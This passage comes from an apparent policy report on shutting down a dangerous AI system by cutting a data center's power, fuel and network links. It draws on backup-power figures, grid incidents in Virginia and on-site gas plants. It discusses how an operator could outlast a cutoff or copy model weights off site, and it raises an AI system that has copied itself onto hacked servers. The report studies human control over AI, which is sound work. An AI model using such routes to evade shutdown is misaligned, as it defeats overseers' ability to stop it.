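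The batteries only have to last until the generators start. A typical battery bank can carry the full load for roughly five to fifteen minutes, and a diesel generator usually takes over in less than a minute. NFPA 110, the American standard for emergency power systems, has a category for systems that restore power within ten seconds. If a generator fails to start, the staff have a few minutes to fix it, switch to a spare or properly shut down the servers it supplies.

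### How long the diesel lasts

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store more. Suppose a utility cuts off a 100 MW site at noon on a Monday, and assume that:

- the generators carry the full 100 MW, including the cooling,
- they burn 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, a reasonable figure for large engines near full load,
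- the tanks hold enough for 24 hours,
- a tanker truck delivers 7,500 gallons.

The site burns 7,000 gallons of fuel an hour, so the 168,000 gallons in its tanks run out at noon on Tuesday. To keep running after that, it needs a fuel truck about every 64 minutes, or 22 to 23 a day. A company with a good fuel contract might manage that for a while.

The operator can also make the fuel last longer by turning off servers. At 25 MW, the same tanks would last until Friday. If the dangerous AI system needed only 5 MW, the operator could shut down everything else and run that system for about 20 days without a fuel delivery. A power cut would therefore do little to stop a determined operator quickly, although the operator would lose most of its business.

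### AI servers without backup power

Some AI data centers have much less protection. Microsoft built its Fairwater site near Atlanta to train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose a location with a reliable grid supply so that the GPUs could run without UPS systems, on-site generation or duplicate power connections. It expects the supply to be available 99.99% of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year.

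Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 321 MW. If the local utility opened the breakers, most of that equipment would probably stop almost at once. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft says it is meant to smooth the power swings that large computing jobs cause. The company may have kept backup power for other equipment, such as the network, since its statement covers only the GPUs.

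This design makes sense for training. A training run normally saves its progress at intervals, so after an outage it can restart from the last saved point and lose only the work since then. A data center that handles payments or hospital records can't accept that kind of interruption.

Fairwater is one company's design, and an AI site that serves customers around the clock may have more backup. Officials planning a cutoff would want to know how much backup the site has. They could learn much of this without entering the building, because generators are visible from above and usually need air permits. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and public disclosures to study such sites.

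### What a sudden cutoff does to the grid

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a big customer is disconnected, power plants briefly produce too much. Their generators speed up, which pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises because the lines are carrying less power.

Automatic controls reduce power plants' output, but Power Magazine notes that a plant already running at its minimum cannot go lower. Operators may also have to switch off capacitor banks, which normally hold the voltage up.

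Several unplanned events in Northern Virginia have shown how data centers respond when their grid supply is disrupted. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried three times to restore it, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each short circuit briefly lowered the voltage nearby.

In one incident, about 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid without the utility disconnecting any of it. Many data centers have controls that count voltage dips and switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. Staff then have to switch the site back to the grid by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and did not return for hours.

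The grid withstood the loss. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal before operators removed capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centers grew.

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 that morning. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW began moving to backup power, which matches the roughly 3,000 MW in Henry's account. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers drawing 1,099 MW to drop off the grid.

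PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some demand had already returned. Demand across PJM's whole region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced power plant output and brought supply and demand back within the required balance limit in nine minutes. NERC's standards allow 30 minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, although the event was the largest of its kind the company had experienced.

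Disconnecting the 300 MW site in Ohio would remove less than a tenth as much demand. PJM could almost certainly balance that, but the voltage near the site would be a bigger concern. If several other data centers were close by, a sudden rise in voltage could make them switch to backup power too, as happened to the second group in Virginia.

A controlled ramp-down avoids most of this. If the site reduced its demand steadily over 15 minutes, load would fall by 20 MW a minute, giving grid operators time to lower generation and adjust the voltage. The data center's staff could also save work and shut down equipment in order. But a ramp-down normally needs the data center operator's help. Without it, the utility might still be able to disconnect a site in stages if the site has separate feeds. TeraWulf's site in Kentucky has five circuits for 482 MW, so opening them one at a time would remove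 about 96 MW at each step, if the load was evenly divided and could not shift to the remaining circuits.

But a ramp-down also warns whoever is running the site. Officials who feared that the operator would use those 15 minutes to copy the AI system elsewhere might reasonably prefer to open all the breakers at once and let PJM deal with the imbalance.

Restoring the power also needs care. NERC warns that a large amount of demand can cause trouble if it returns uncontrolled, and it recommends that agreements with large customers set how quickly they may reconnect. A judge who orders a utility to restore service immediately should probably still allow enough time for a controlled reconnection.

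New reliability standards may make accidental transfers less common. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads. PJM expects requirements in 2027 for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. The requirements would stop a data center from leaving the grid over a minor disturbance, but would not prevent it from running on its generators after the utility cuts it off.

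### Data centers with their own power plants

Backup generators sit idle most of the year, but some data centers, such as xAI's Colossus 2, generate their own power in normal operation. Losing the utility's supply may hardly affect them.

TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* describes eight converted aircraft engines in Mississippi that power the supercomputer. Each can produce up to 50 MW, or 400 MW in total. OpenAI adopted gas turbines in 2025 at its first Stargate data center, in Abilene, Texas. In April 2026, the data center developer Crusoe ordered 13 generators from the company that converts the engines. If they are the same size, they could produce up to 650 MW.

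Companies mostly use these generators because connecting to the grid is slow. The International Energy Agency estimates that connecting a 100 MW data center in Northern Virginia can take about seven years, TechRadar reports. An analyst at Rystad Energy said that a developer using these generators can have a data center running in 24 months. Escaping a utility's control may be only a side effect, but it would help an operator that expected a dispute.

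Much larger plants are planned. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* counts 17.5 gigawatts (GW) of new gas generation for Amazon, including a 7.65 GW plant in West Texas and the 4.5 GW Homer City plant in Pennsylvania. Homer City's developers expect its first turbines to produce power in 2027. In Louisiana, ONE Nuclear Energy has signed a letter of intent for a 2.88 GW gas plant beside a data center (Bonner, 2026, *ONE Nuclear Energy executes LOI for 2.88GWh BESS and gas plant*). The project would include a battery able to deliver 700 MW for about four hours. A letter of intent is an early step, so this plant may never be built.

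These totals overstate how much generation data centers will control, because utilities are building some of the plants. Biz New Orleans' *Could Alternatives Reduce Hyperion's Reliance on Gas?* describes ten gas plants, totaling about 7.5 GW, associated with Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The plants are part of Entergy's supply plan, and regulators have so far approved only three. Such plants don't make a data center independent of its utility, because Entergy could keep them running and still open the breakers that feed the site.

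Even a data center with its own turbines may have trouble when the grid connection opens. A plant that normally runs in step with the grid then has to hold the frequency by itself, and a sudden swing in the servers' demand could trip it. Batteries help. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a July satellite image shows 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, at the company's Memphis hub. Assuming each stores 4 megawatt-hours, they could run a 300 MW load for more than nine hours.

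### Stopping the fuel and the generators

To shut down a data center with its own gas turbines, officials would have to do more than get the electric utility to disconnect it. Cutting off the gas supply is the most promising option, because these sites usually store little or no gas. Without gas, the turbines would probably shut down within minutes unless they could switch to diesel.

The pipeline company or the local gas utility controls the gas valve. FERC regulates the rates and terms of interstate pipelines, and state commissions regulate most local gas companies, so either supplier would need grounds to stop deliveries, much as an electric utility does. A customer may also hold a firm contract, under which the pipeline reserves capacity for it. *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Entergy has signed firm contracts for enough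 gas to supply ten new plants in Louisiana. The operator of a data center with its own gas plant could seek the same kind of contract, which would make a sudden cutoff harder to justify.

Memphis's city utility, MLGW, sells both gas and electricity. If a data center there ran its turbines on MLGW's gas, the utility could cut off both, but the customer would have the same right to be heard that the Crafts had, since their case also covered gas.

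Diesel is harder to stop because the operator owns the fuel already in its tanks and can buy more from many distributors. Distributors generally don't have a utility's duty to serve, so one that learned what was happening could decline new orders, subject to its contract, but the operator would then call another. Police would probably need a court order or emergency powers to turn the trucks away.

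State environmental agencies usually issue the air permits for backup generators, and the EPA can enforce them. These permits often limit the hours a generator may run for testing and other ordinary purposes but allow more use in an emergency. The operator would argue that losing its grid supply is an emergency, even if the utility cut it off for breaking the tariff. The agency could reply that the operator caused the outage and could end it by fixing the breach.

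A power shortage would weaken this control. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Spotlight PA (2026) that federal emergency orders exempt generators from pollution rules. PJM's authority to call on data centers' backup generators comes from the same kind of order. A federal agency could therefore lift the permit limits an official was relying on, at least while the order lasted.

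A permit also doesn't stop an engine by itself. An operator that ignores one may face fines and a lawsuit, but the lawsuit can be slow, as in the case over xAI's turbines.

That leaves the generators themselves, which only the operator's staff normally control. A 100 MW site with 2.5 MW generators would have at least 40 of them, and someone would have to shut down each one without hurting anyone or damaging the electrical equipment. Cooperative staff could manage this, but it could take most of a day for marshals with a court order and no plans of the building.

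### Amazon's changes in Mississippi

Amazon has had to prepare for losing grid power at some of its data centers. Earlier in 2026, Entergy warned Amazon that its Mississippi data centers would have to start going off the grid at peak times so that the utility could supply other customers, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

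The warning led Amazon to modify the automatic system that switches its data centers from the grid to gas generators and other backup sources, according to a short Chinese-language account, 东方财富网's *AI数据中心用电狂飙 美国密西西比州发出电力预警* (2026). The account attributes this to the same two people and gives no technical details. Amazon presumably wanted the sites to be able to switch to their own power and keep running when Entergy needed capacity.

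That helps other customers in a heat wave. It should also make Amazon's data centers better able to withstand a cutoff for any other reason, because an automatic switch works the same way whether the utility is short of power or following a court order.

Cleanview expects Amazon to have 1.5 GW of data center capacity in Mississippi by the end of 2027. Entergy is spending $3.4 billion on 2.3 GW of new gas generation to serve it, so the peak-time shortage may ease as those plants open. Entergy will own the plants, so it will still control the supply apart from Amazon's own generators.

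Outsiders will have trouble learning when Entergy may interrupt that supply. A 2024 state law exempted Entergy's contract with Amazon from review by Mississippi's utility commission, and Cleanview searched the commission's records for the deal and found almost nothing. A state official might have to ask Entergy or Amazon how quickly Entergy could lawfully disconnect one of these data centers.

### Copies and work at other sites

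A trained AI model is a set of files, and a company that offers one to the public usually keeps copies in several places. Cutting power to one building doesn't erase the copies elsewhere or the files on that building's storage drives, which will still be there when the power returns.

An operator could also send a new copy of a model off site after the breakers open. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds. Batteries that lasted five minutes would leave enough time if they also powered the storage and network equipment. To prevent this, officials would have to get the site's outside network connections cut first, which means dealing with telecommunications companies as well as the utility.

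Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to share work. A dedicated network links the Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin and to older AI supercomputers, and Microsoft can assign jobs across the combined system. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that training a model now takes the infrastructure of several data centers rather than one.

If Georgia officials got the Atlanta site disconnected, a job running across the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites would lose many of its GPUs and might stop. Microsoft could then restart it in Wisconsin from the last saved point, if enough machines were free there. The job would run more slowly, but the Georgia officials could not stop it through their local utility. Somebody would have to find grounds for disconnection under Wisconsin's rules and persuade a second utility to act.

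Disconnection is easier when one company owns all the sites and is willing and able to list them. An AI system that had copied itself onto hacked or rented servers, as investigators might fear after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, could be running in buildings whose owners did not know it was there. Some of those buildings might be abroad, where an American court order would not bind the local utility.
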